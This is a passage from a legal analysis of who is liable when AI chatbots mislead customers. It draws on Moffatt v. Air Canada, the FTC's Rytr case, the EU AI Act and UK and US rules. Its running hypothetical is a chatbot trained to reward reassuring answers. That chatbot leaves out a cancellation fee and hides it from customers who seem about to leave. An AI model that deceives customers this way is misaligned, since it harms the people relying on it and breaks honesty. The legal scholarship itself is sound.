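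The majority's approach suits a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. The trial judge had stressed that B2C2's software did only what it was programmed to do, and he left open what should happen with more independent AI. Nobody at the developer or the deployer wrote the chatbot's answer, "Yes, you can cancel at any time," but a court could still ask whether staff knew about the tendency that produced it, for instance from a test in which the chatbot left out the fee 60 times in 100. The majority in *Quoine* also considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned up to the moment of the contract. For a chatbot, that would include complaints and test results from after its release.

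It is hard to say how specific this knowledge must be. General knowledge that models make mistakes cannot be enough for actual malice, just as it is not enough for fraud. In 1968 the Supreme Court said that a reckless publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. Engineers who know that their model often invents criminal records for real people have some reason for such doubts. If they had also read a letter from Starbuck listing the accusations against him, they would have a much stronger reason to doubt the next output that repeated them.

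Asking only what staff knew also again gives companies a reason to keep them ignorant. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), largely avoid this problem. They compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions, and argue that the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. A company that should have reduced the risk of misleading answers would then be liable whatever its engineers believed.

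Asking whether the company took reasonable precautions is probably the best approach to most misleading chatbots, because that is easier to answer than whether the company knew something. But courts cannot use this approach for fraud or actual malice, which require more than carelessness. In those cases, what the staff knew about the model's tendencies is better evidence of the company's knowledge than what the model contains.

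### Intent as a legal tool

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that Ayres and Balkin give up on intent too easily, because lawyers have never used the word only to describe someone's state of mind. Courts use intent to decide which agreements are binding and who deserves blame, and they often infer or impute it. The paper therefore proposes treating some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without claiming that the AI is conscious or making it a legal person. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies behind the AI.

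Gervais and Nay's clearest support comes from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. Gervais and Nay argue that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent.

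Suppose a chatbot consistently hides the cancellation fee from customers who seem about to leave, but mentions it to everyone else. Under the *Quoine* approach, a claimant would have to show what the staff knew about this pattern. The claimant might not have to prove that if a court instead treated the pattern itself as intentional and attributed it to the deployer.

That seems reasonable for deciding whether the customer has a binding contract, and on what terms, but it is less convincing for fraud. *Lucy v. Zehmer* protected a buyer who took the seller at his word, but it did not treat a seller who was joking as a liar. Gervais and Nay are right that courts infer criminal intent from circumstantial evidence, but a defendant can answer that evidence by showing he made an honest mistake. If the system's behaviour alone were enough to prove intent, it is unclear what an honest company could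 show in reply.

### Blaming the chatbot itself

A few philosophers go further and ask whether the AI itself could be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. He discusses a ferry company with sloppy procedures at every level, where no individual's share of the blame seemed to match the harm. Many philosophers would fill that gap by blaming the company itself, and List argues that AI systems may create similar gaps even if everyone involved was careful.

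A gap in responsibility does not justify blaming just anything, since nobody holds a hurricane responsible for the damage it does. List proposes three conditions for holding a system responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, have the information needed for those judgements, and have control over what it does. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three. The cancellation chatbot could plausibly meet the second if it had the terms, but that would not show that it met the other two. List also thinks that designers, owners and operators can be responsible for their own parts in what a system does, so blaming the system would not necessarily excuse them.

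In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr bases his argument on what speakers owe their listeners. A person who tells you that the bank is open on Sunday owes it to you to be right, and may owe you an apology if it is closed. Löhr imagines a home assistant, sold by Amazon, that continues to learn from its owner. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks it would be odd to demand an apology from Amazon, which neither chose nor could have predicted those words. He concludes that either the assistant is responsible in some new and broader sense or it never really said anything, and he prefers the first option.

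Most philosophers he discusses disagree. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for its assertions, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel regard a chatbot as speaking on behalf of the people who designed it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that a chatbot has no interests of its own, so losing credibility is not bad for it. If they are right, blaming a chatbot would not be a sanction in the usual sense.

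Löhr's example is convincing partly because the mistake is trivial and the owner agreed to let the assistant learn. Löhr accepts that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if the errors continued for months, and that an order placed through the assistant is a contract with Amazon. The cancellation answer is more like the order than the weather report because it concerns the terms of a contract with the subscription company, which sent the bill and has the customer's 120 euros.

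## Can knowledge split between separate companies be added together?

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court could combine what the subscription company's marketers knew about the prompt with what its lawyers knew about the fee. But only the developer's testers knew that the model tends to reassure people. They work for a different company, and the developer's contract with the subscription company may not mention test results.

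### One employer at a time

The collective knowledge doctrine builds on imputation, which attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer because the employee acts for the employer. Judge Bownes's opinion in the Bank of New England case refers to a corporation's "collective knowledge of its employees", and the cases about the trucking company and the government contractor also involved a single employer. The developer's testers do not act for the subscription company, so the usual reason for attributing their knowledge to it is missing.

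An employer also has powers over its staff that a customer lacks over its supplier. The bank could train its tellers, order them to report large withdrawals and discipline them if they did not. The subscription company cannot order the developer's testers to explain their results, and it probably would not know whom to ask. Even common ownership does not automatically merge two companies' knowledge. In the Captain Cook College case, the court held the parent company liable because of what the parent's own chief operating officer knew and did.

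It is also unclear which company would be treated as having the combined knowledge. Inside one company, what the employees collectively know counts as that company's knowledge. If a court combined what the testers, marketers and lawyers knew, it would have to decide whether to attribute all of it to the deployer, the developer or both. If that included the developer, one with 10,000 business customers would "know" the cancellation terms of all 10,000, although nobody there had read any of them.

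The argument for combining the knowledge anyway is the one Bownes made about departments. If one company trained the model, wrote the prompt and set the fee, a court could put all three facts together. If that company closed its research team and rented a model instead, its customers might hear the same answer and pay the same 120 euros, but the company would no longer be responsible for knowing how the model behaves. Most companies rent models because training one is expensive, but a rule that lowers their legal risk when they outsource gives them another reason to do it.

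The usual objection to adding knowledge together is that separate companies cannot be expected to share what they know. The developer's test results may be trade secrets, and the deployer's complaint files contain personal data. Some sharing may be illegal. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the litigation over RealPage, whose software allegedly used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. The US government has since proposed court judgments that would stop two large landlords from using such software with competitors' non-public data. A company should not be held responsible for facts that its business partners had no right to give it.

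That reply is convincing for most of what companies know, but not for the testers' finding, which the developer could pass on in a sentence without revealing anyone's data. Diamantis's test for knowledge within a company, which considers how easily it could have brought the facts together, would favour sharing here too. But although being easy to share is a reason to require the developer to tell the deployer, it does not mean that the deployer already knew.

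If a manager at the subscription company asks the developer not to send test results because she suspects what they contain, she is wilfully blind, and the reply does not protect her either.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the moral version of this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), calling it the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

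Thompson preferred to judge officials by what each of them contributed and whether each had a good excuse, such as ignorance. Ignorance is a poor excuse, though, for someone who ought to have found out. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little to do with the decision, and he rejected blaming the group as a whole, because that can let every individual off.

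Both of the solutions Thompson rejected work even less well for a chain of companies, because nobody heads both the developer and the deployer, and the two do not decide as a group. That leaves his own approach of asking what each company did and what it should have found out. The legal doctrines that reach across company boundaries mostly take this approach, but they usually require more than a contribution to the harm.

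### Agency

Under US law, one company can be another's agent only if both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The law then usually treats the principal as knowing what the agent learned while doing the job. If the subscription company hires an outside call centre to handle cancellations in its name, complaints to the call centre would probably count as complaints to the company.

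A developer does not fit this description well, because it trains one model for all its customers and the subscription company does not control what the training rewards. The model cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because only a legal person can agree to act for someone else.

A software supplier can come closer to being an agent if it takes over a task that its customers' employees used to do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software. In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the applicant had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it the job of recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

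A developer whose model answers a company's customers has arguably taken over one of the company's tasks too. But the statutes in *Mobley* expressly cover an employer's agents, and the claims that went ahead did not require an intent to discriminate. The ruling offers a way to sue a supplier directly, but it does not suggest that a court would combine the supplier's knowledge with that of the companies it supplies to prove fraud.

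### Aiding and abetting

A company can also be liable for helping another company do wrong. Under the traditional test in US civil law, the helper must have known that the other's conduct was a breach of duty and given it substantial assistance or encouragement. Criminal law generally also requires that the helper intended the crime to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Supplying a general service that someone misuses is not enough.

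Just Security compares two prosecutions to show how courts tell culpable help from ordinary business. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Three of its officers were convicted at trial, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx, by contrast, gave suspect online pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case against it four days into the trial. The comparison suggests that it matters how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited wrongdoers, and whether the company had built its business around them.

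A developer that sells the same model to thousands of honest companies resembles FedEx on all three points. It would be more like Backpage if its engineers helped the subscription company refine a prompt until customers stopped noticing the fee.

Aiding and abetting also requires a wrong by someone else. If nobody at the subscription company committed fraud, the developer had no fraud to assist. Although the doctrine can extend guilt from one company to another, it does not allow a court to combine two companies' innocent mistakes into guilt.

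### Innocent agents

Sometimes a company that makes a false statement is innocent, but the person who caused it to do so is guilty. Under a US federal statute, a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit the act of a crime is punishable as if he had done it himself. Lawyers call the person he uses an innocent agent.

If a manager at the subscription company gives an outside marketing agency a false version of the terms, with no cancellation fee, so that the agency will write a misleading prompt in good faith, the manager is dishonest even though the agency is innocent. The seller in *Armstrong v Strain* would have been dishonest in the same way if he had deliberately kept his agent ignorant.

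Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system the quintessential innocent agent because it can carry out a harmful act but cannot have a guilty mind. The comparison is fair, but it adds little when a person uses a chatbot to cheat someone, since nobody doubts that people can commit fraud with machines. It is more useful when another company's honest employees stand between the planner and the victim. Even then, the prosecutor must find a planner with a guilty mind, and nobody in the original cancellation example had one.

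### Means and instrumentalities

The FTC has a broader way to pursue suppliers. It can take action against a company that gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, even if the company never deals with consumers itself.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), written before Ferguson became the FTC's chairman, traces this theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted Hosiery had sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court still held it responsible, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

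Most later cases involved a supplier whose product was itself deceptive, or who wrote misleading sales material for others to repeat. A supplier of something with honest uses can also be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, and that company used it to mislead people about who had made the clocks it sold. The clockmaker was also liable because it knew about this and did nothing.

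"Reason to know" is a much lower standard than aiding and abetting requires. Since the FTC does not have to prove that the buyer intended to deceive anyone, the theory could apply even if both companies were honest. This makes it the closest US law comes to holding a supplier responsible for a deception that nobody planned. But only the FTC can use it, because consumers cannot sue under Section 5.

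### The case against Rytr

The FTC tested this theory on an AI company in 2024. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 uses, including emails, story plots and reviews. For a review, the user chose a tone and entered a few words, and the tool wrote the text. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The resulting review described a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

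The FTC alleged that reviews like this would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. According to the complaint, one subscriber produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, which is even harder to explain innocently.

The Commission announced the case on 25 September 2024, with two of its five members dissenting. Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. The order was due to last 20 years, with some exceptions (Federal Register, 2024). The FTC, by then under Ferguson's chairmanship, set it aside on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

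The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects three recognised grounds for means-and-instrumentalities liability. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had created deceptive marketing material. The tool was not inherently deceptive, because an honest customer could use it for a first draft and then correct the details. Although Rytr's records showed that some subscribers generated thousands of reviews, the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that they were using those reviews to deceive people. The complaint also did not identify any published review.

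The FTC rejected a separate charge that the tool was unfair to consumers, because the complaint had not shown a likely substantial injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. It also cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and concluded that this order was one of them.

The absence of published reviews is the best reason for setting the order aside, since a false review in a private draft misleads nobody. The reasoning about knowledge is less convincing. No honest shopper needs 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, so Rytr's records arguably gave it some reason to know about the misuse. Ferguson's dissent compared the tool to pencils, paper and word processors, which people can also use to write lies. But Rytr's tool supplied false details itself, such as a dog that sheds less, so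 it contributed more to the lie than a pencil does.

No court ruled on either version of the case, because the 2024 order was a settlement and Rytr agreed to its removal. Both sides accepted that a supplier can be liable for a tool with honest uses if it has reason to know that a particular customer will deceive people with it. General evidence that the cancellation model is too reassuring would probably not meet that standard, but a letter to the developer from a consumer group, with 40 transcripts from the subscription company's chatbot, might meet it.

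### The Operational Agency Graph

Mukherjee and Chang propose a tool, the Operational Agency Graph, for comparing what each company contributed. It is a diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved in a harm, with arrows showing how they influenced one another. AI systems cannot be liable, but the diagram includes them so that their behaviour can be traced to the people and companies that shaped it.

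Each arrow has a label, such as "control prompt" or "system design", and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. A court would choose the weight by considering three kinds of evidence. The system's goals, including what its training rewarded, would stand in for intent. Its ability to predict harm, including any warnings in its logs, would stand in for foresight. Its safeguards would show whether the company had taken reasonable care.

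One of Mukherjee and Chang's case studies is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in which rental applicants sued over software that scored prospective tenants. The applicants alleged that the score relied too heavily on credit history and failed to account properly for government housing vouchers, which guarantee part of the rent, and that this disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants. Mukherjee and Chang draw one arrow from SafeRent to the software, for designing the score, and another from the landlord, for choosing and using it. The landlord's arrow matters because a company that buys a flawed tool may have been careless, whatever the supplier did.

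They cite SafeRent's settlement, in which the company agreed to restrict its use of scores for voucher holders for five years, as evidence that a safer design was feasible. That is reasonable, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so the change does not show that the original design was negligent. The case also involved a kind of discrimination claim that does not require intent, so it cannot show how the graph would perform where a claimant has to prove a guilty state of mind.

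A graph of the cancellation answer might look like this:

| Arrow to the chatbot from | Main evidence | Possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rewarded reassuring answers; testers knew of the tendency | Moderate |
| Deployer | Told the chatbot not to raise fees; nobody compared the prompt with the terms | Heavy |
| User | Asked an ordinary question about leaving | Light |

The table is a useful list of what to investigate, but a lawyer for the deployer could easily argue for swapping the first two weights. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the weights are a matter of judgement for the judge or jury. Their three kinds of evidence make that judgement more orderly, but don't determine how much weight a bad reward should get relative to a bad prompt.

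They also go too far in arguing that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training data. That repeats the mistake of treating a newspaper as knowing everything in its files. Warnings the system itself logged are better evidence of foresight, if somebody at the company could reasonably have been expected to read them.

Mukherjee and Chang also acknowledge that some unexpected behaviour may be impossible to trace to a particular design choice, and that the graph does not itself prove causation or loss. The graph depends on records that a customer can usually get only by suing, and few people would sue over 120 euros. Using the graph would be more practical for a regulator or a large group of customers.

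Despite the comparison with collective knowledge, the graph keeps the developer and the deployer separate, each with its own arrow and its own evidence, and does not combine what they knew. This is probably an advantage, because a court could use the graph without deciding that either company knew the other's secrets.

### Duties to pass information on

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by requiring a company to share important information before anyone is harmed. If the developer tells the deployer that its model tends to leave out bad news, the deployer knows this itself, and a court doesn't have to attribute the developer's knowledge to it. A developer that doesn't share the information breaches its own duty to disclose.

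The EU AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, their developers must give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model while protecting trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

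These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties.

The subscription company would probably be entitled to the documentation, because running the chatbot under its own name can make it a "provider" under the Act. If it had instead bought a finished chatbot from a software firm, the developer would owe the documentation to that firm, and the people writing the prompt might not receive it.

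The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the deployer and give it the necessary information. For example, a company that turned its customer-service chatbot into a tool that decides who gets credit could become a provider of a high-risk system.

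That rule would not help with the cancellation fee, because answering questions about subscriptions is not a high-risk use. The Omnibus has also delayed most of the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and CMS. Writing a system prompt does not make the deployer responsible for the developer's documentation. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider of that model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

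### A ban based on objective or effect

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them, or is meant to lead them, to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

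The ban applies if distorting people's behaviour is either the objective or the effect. A regulator that can show the effect therefore does not need to combine two companies' knowledge to prove that either intended it. This is an advantage over fraud law, though the word "purposefully" leaves open whether the technique itself must be deliberate. The ban covers both putting a system on the market and using it, so it can apply to developers and deployers.

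The cancellation answer would probably fall outside the ban. The instruction "Do not raise fees unless asked" might count as a deceptive technique, but an unexpected bill for 120 euros is unlikely to be significant harm for most customers. European consumer law is better for them because it doesn't require significant harm. The ban would matter more if a chatbot used similar tactics to sell people loans they could not repay.

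### What the developer should say about reassuring answers

The AI Act does not clearly require the developer to tell the deployer that it rewarded reassurance. The minimum contents of the documentation that developers must give other companies include the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and information about its training data. The Act lists what the model was designed to optimise for separately, among the information that the developer must record and give to regulators on request. This information is at least as useful to the deployer, whose instructions may strengthen the model's tendency to reassure.

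The general duty to explain the model's limitations partly fills this gap. A known tendency to leave out unwelcome facts is a limitation in any ordinary sense, so the developer should disclose it even if the reward stays confidential. A standard warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not give anyone a good understanding of that tendency.

A useful notice would describe the tendency, when it occurs and what reduces it. For instance, the developer might report that when customers asked about leaving a service, the model failed to mention a known charge in 30 of 100 test conversations. That figure rose to 60 when the model was instructed to stress the positives and fell to 2 when it was instructed to state all charges. The developer could write this without knowing about the subscription company or its fee.

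Deployers also need to send information back to developers. The subscription company will hear from misled customers long before the developer does, but the AI Act requires deployers to report problems to providers mainly for high-risk systems. For an ordinary chatbot, the contract would have to require these reports. If the deployer forwarded 40 complaints, the developer would know that its model was misleading people and could warn its other customers or change the training.

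Too much disclosure can hide important warnings. A developer worried about liability could list every weakness it has ever found, burying the sentence about fees in a 200-page document. A court or regulator should therefore ask both whether the developer included the important warnings and whether it made them easy to find.

Once the deployer has a clear notice, it holds all three facts. Even if the notice goes unread in the purchasing department while the marketers write the prompt and the lawyers keep the terms, the deployer can no longer say that another company held the missing fact.

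## When is the deployer responsible for what its chatbot says?

A customer who receives an unexpected 120-euro bill may not need to prove what the subscription company knew. To claim negligent misrepresentation, she has to show that the company misled her by failing to take reasonable care. But she must first show that the chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement, even though nobody at the company wrote or read it.

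### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

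Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. Later accounts, including a BBC article quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), often present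 the separate-entity claim as the airline's own words. Air Canada's actual argument was hardly better, because companies are routinely liable for what their human staff tell customers.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. Relying on the chatbot was reasonable, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His own figures for the two tickets give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the arithmetic cost Moffatt C$20.)

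The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not discuss who built it, how it was tested or why it made the mistake. The airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been a much simpler program that repeated prepared text. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, called the ruling a "low-level decision" in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed".

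In effect, Rivers inferred carelessness from the mistake itself. That inference is fair when a company publishes two contradictory pages, since anyone could have compared them, but it is harder to justify when a language model answers correctly 999 times and wrongly once. A company that could prove such a record might well have won, but Air Canada offered no such evidence and did not even produce the contract terms it said protected it.

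The subscription customer could use most of Rivers's reasoning. His test covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones, so it would not matter that she could literally cancel at any time. She would still have to prove the answer caused her loss. If she asked before subscribing, she could argue she would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If she had already subscribed, she may have owed the fee whatever the chatbot told her, and she would need to show that the truth would have persuaded her to stay.

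### Holding out a chatbot as the company's voice

Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. To reduce the uncertainty in England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement in July 2026. Six barristers drafted it, according to Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. The Statement covers unintended harm.

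The taskforce applies the idea of "holding out" to chatbots. If a shop puts someone behind its counter, customers can assume the person speaks for the shop. A court would likewise probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may do this just by putting the chatbot on its website, which implies that it has authorised what customers find there. Holding out leads to the same result as Rivers's reasoning, but it also covers a chatbot that answers the phone or runs inside another company's messaging app.

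A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the users of another company's chatbot, although a developer that runs its own chatbot can also be the deployer. A company is less likely to be responsible for the accuracy of text that it merely passes on and clearly labels as AI-generated and unchecked.

All this is still a prediction, because no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person (Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026).

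The taskforce also differs from Rivers on how to prove negligence. It would look for carelessness in the human decisions that allowed the false answer, such as those about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the answer. That should help a deployer whose chatbot gave a false answer despite thorough testing.

If a company's failure to keep records makes it hard to establish what happened, an English court can draw inferences against the company or treat the customer's evidence more generously. If the chatbot's answer persuaded the customer to sign a contract with the company, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 generally requires the company to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the answer. Since nobody at the subscription company knew of the answer, a court would probably have to ask instead whether the company had reasonable grounds to trust the chatbot on that subject.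 That would be difficult to prove if the company had never tested the chatbot with questions about cancellation.

### Vicarious liability

The taskforce rejects applying vicarious liability to a chatbot, even one that does an employee's job. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another person committed. For example, an employer is often liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no liability that a company could share.

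If a support worker carelessly copies a false answer from a chatbot into an email, the employer can be vicariously liable for the worker's negligence. Oddly, the rule removes that route to compensation if the company replaces the worker with the chatbot and it sends the same email. Holding out mostly solves this problem for false statements, because the customer can treat the email as the company's own. It helps less with negligence, because the customer must still find someone at the company who was careless.

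An exception applies to the few relationships in which the law imposes a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool could be liable for harm from a defect in the tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps to protect patients. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, stress that such duties are rare, but say they may also arise in prisons, care homes and schools. A business that sells subscriptions is very unlikely to owe its customers a duty of this kind.

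### Deceit by prompt

The taskforce accepts that a company could commit deceit through a chatbot. According to Slaughter and May's summary, a person is liable only if he either knew enough about the "parameters" of the AI's statement and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about its truth. Read literally, this means recklessness would be enough even if he did not intend anyone to rely on the statement.

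The passage Enyo Law quotes from the Statement is stricter. The developer or user must have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it. This version is more likely to be right, since English law has long required that the defendant intend the claimant to rely on the statement.

A&O Shearman explains that a fraud claim over a chatbot's answer requires enough human involvement in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment, but nobody has to have read the answer itself. If that were required, a company could avoid fraud claims by letting a machine choose the words. A manager who knows about a cancellation fee and instructs the chatbot to tell customers that leaving is free could be liable for thousands of answers he never sees.

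The subscription company's marketers are harder to classify. They set the parameters by writing "do not raise fees unless asked", and they wanted customers to act on the answers by subscribing. But they had not read the terms, so a claimant would have to prove that they did not care whether customers got a true impression. Nothing in the taskforce's test would let her rely on the lawyers' knowledge instead.

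The Legal Statement does not bind judges, and Mills & Reeve, another law firm, quotes its warning that it is "not intended to be legal advice". But it will probably be influential. Whittaker, who advised on it, says English courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find the new statement persuasive.

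### Laws against blaming the AI

Utah and California have passed laws that stop companies from using an AI system as an excuse. Each law is narrower than that description suggests:

| Law | Claims it covers | Excuse it bars | What a company can still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah consumer law | Breaches of statutes that the state's consumer-protection division enforces | Generative AI made the statement, did the act or helped to further the breach | There was no breach, or the statute itself provides a defence |
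| Utah defamation law | Libel and slander | AI or other technology created the content | The content was true, or another ordinary defence applies |
| California's AB 316 | Civil actions over harm allegedly caused by AI | The AI caused the harm autonomously | The harm was unforeseeable, something else caused it, or others share the fault |

The Utah Legislature passed the state's consumer provision in 2024 in *S.B. 149*, and it is now in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The provision does not apply to ordinary claims for negligent misrepresentation or deceit, and the state must still prove that the company broke a consumer law.

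It used to be harder to hold a deployer in Utah responsible for what its chatbot said. As of January 2025, according to FindLaw, the state's list of specific deceptive acts covered only a supplier that acted "knowingly or intentionally". A company could not blame its chatbot for misleading a customer, but it could still say that none of its staff knew. The Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2026), in the version in force since May 2026, no longer has those words at the head of the list. For a deployer whose staff never read the chatbot's answers, this change may matter more than the ban on blaming the AI.

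Another defence depends on the precautions a supplier took. *Kleyweg v. Memorial Estates*, an older case available on Justia, concerned goods and services not delivered on time. As the court described it, Utah's consumer act limited what a customer could recover if the supplier proved that a violation was a genuine error and that it had reasonable procedures to avoid such errors. A deployer could make that argument by defending its own testing, without blaming the chatbot.

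Utah also requires companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. If a company's chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation, the company is safe from enforcement of that rule, but this safe harbour does not excuse a misleading answer about fees.

The defamation provision in the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026) requires a person to send the publisher a written notice before suing over AI-generated content. The notice must identify the content and explain why it is false. If the publisher removes the content within ten days, the person can recover only actual damages. This works well for an article on a website but badly for a chatbot, because deleting one conversation does not stop the model from generating the same accusation again. The notice may still help a later claimant prove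 that the company knew of the problem, much as Robby Starbuck hopes to use his letters to Google.

California's AB 316 covers many more claims. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still present this evidence, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025).

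The law may have little direct effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis identified no defendant that had succeeded with the barred defence, and it cited Air Canada as an example of a failed attempt. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. The floor analysis nevertheless reports a warning that the bill could add significantly to court costs by making claimants more likely to win. That is hard to reconcile with there being no known case in which the defence worked.

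A company barred from arguing that the model acted on its own can still argue, perhaps about the same surprising output, that no reasonable company could have foreseen it. To make that argument, though, the company must discuss its own conduct, including what it tested and what complaints it had received. England may reach much the same position without a statute, since the taskforce expects developers and deployers to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

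If the cancellation case arose in California, the deployer could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot chose its own words. It could blame the developer's training or argue that the customer should have read the terms. But it would have difficulty arguing that the omission was unforeseeable, because it had told the chatbot not to mention fees.

### Should deployers answer first?

There is a good argument for letting customers claim against the deployer first. The deployer chose to have a chatbot talk to them, to save money or make sales. It also has the facts customers ask about, such as its cancellation terms, which the developer has not read. It can give those terms to the chatbot, ask it 100 questions about cancelling and check the answers. Customers have a contract with the deployer and may not know whose model they are talking to.

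A deployer can fairly reply that it cannot see or change the model's training. The KnownLieBench results suggest that two shops with identical prompts could treat their customers very differently because of training that neither controlled. A developer may also update the model after the deployer has tested it.

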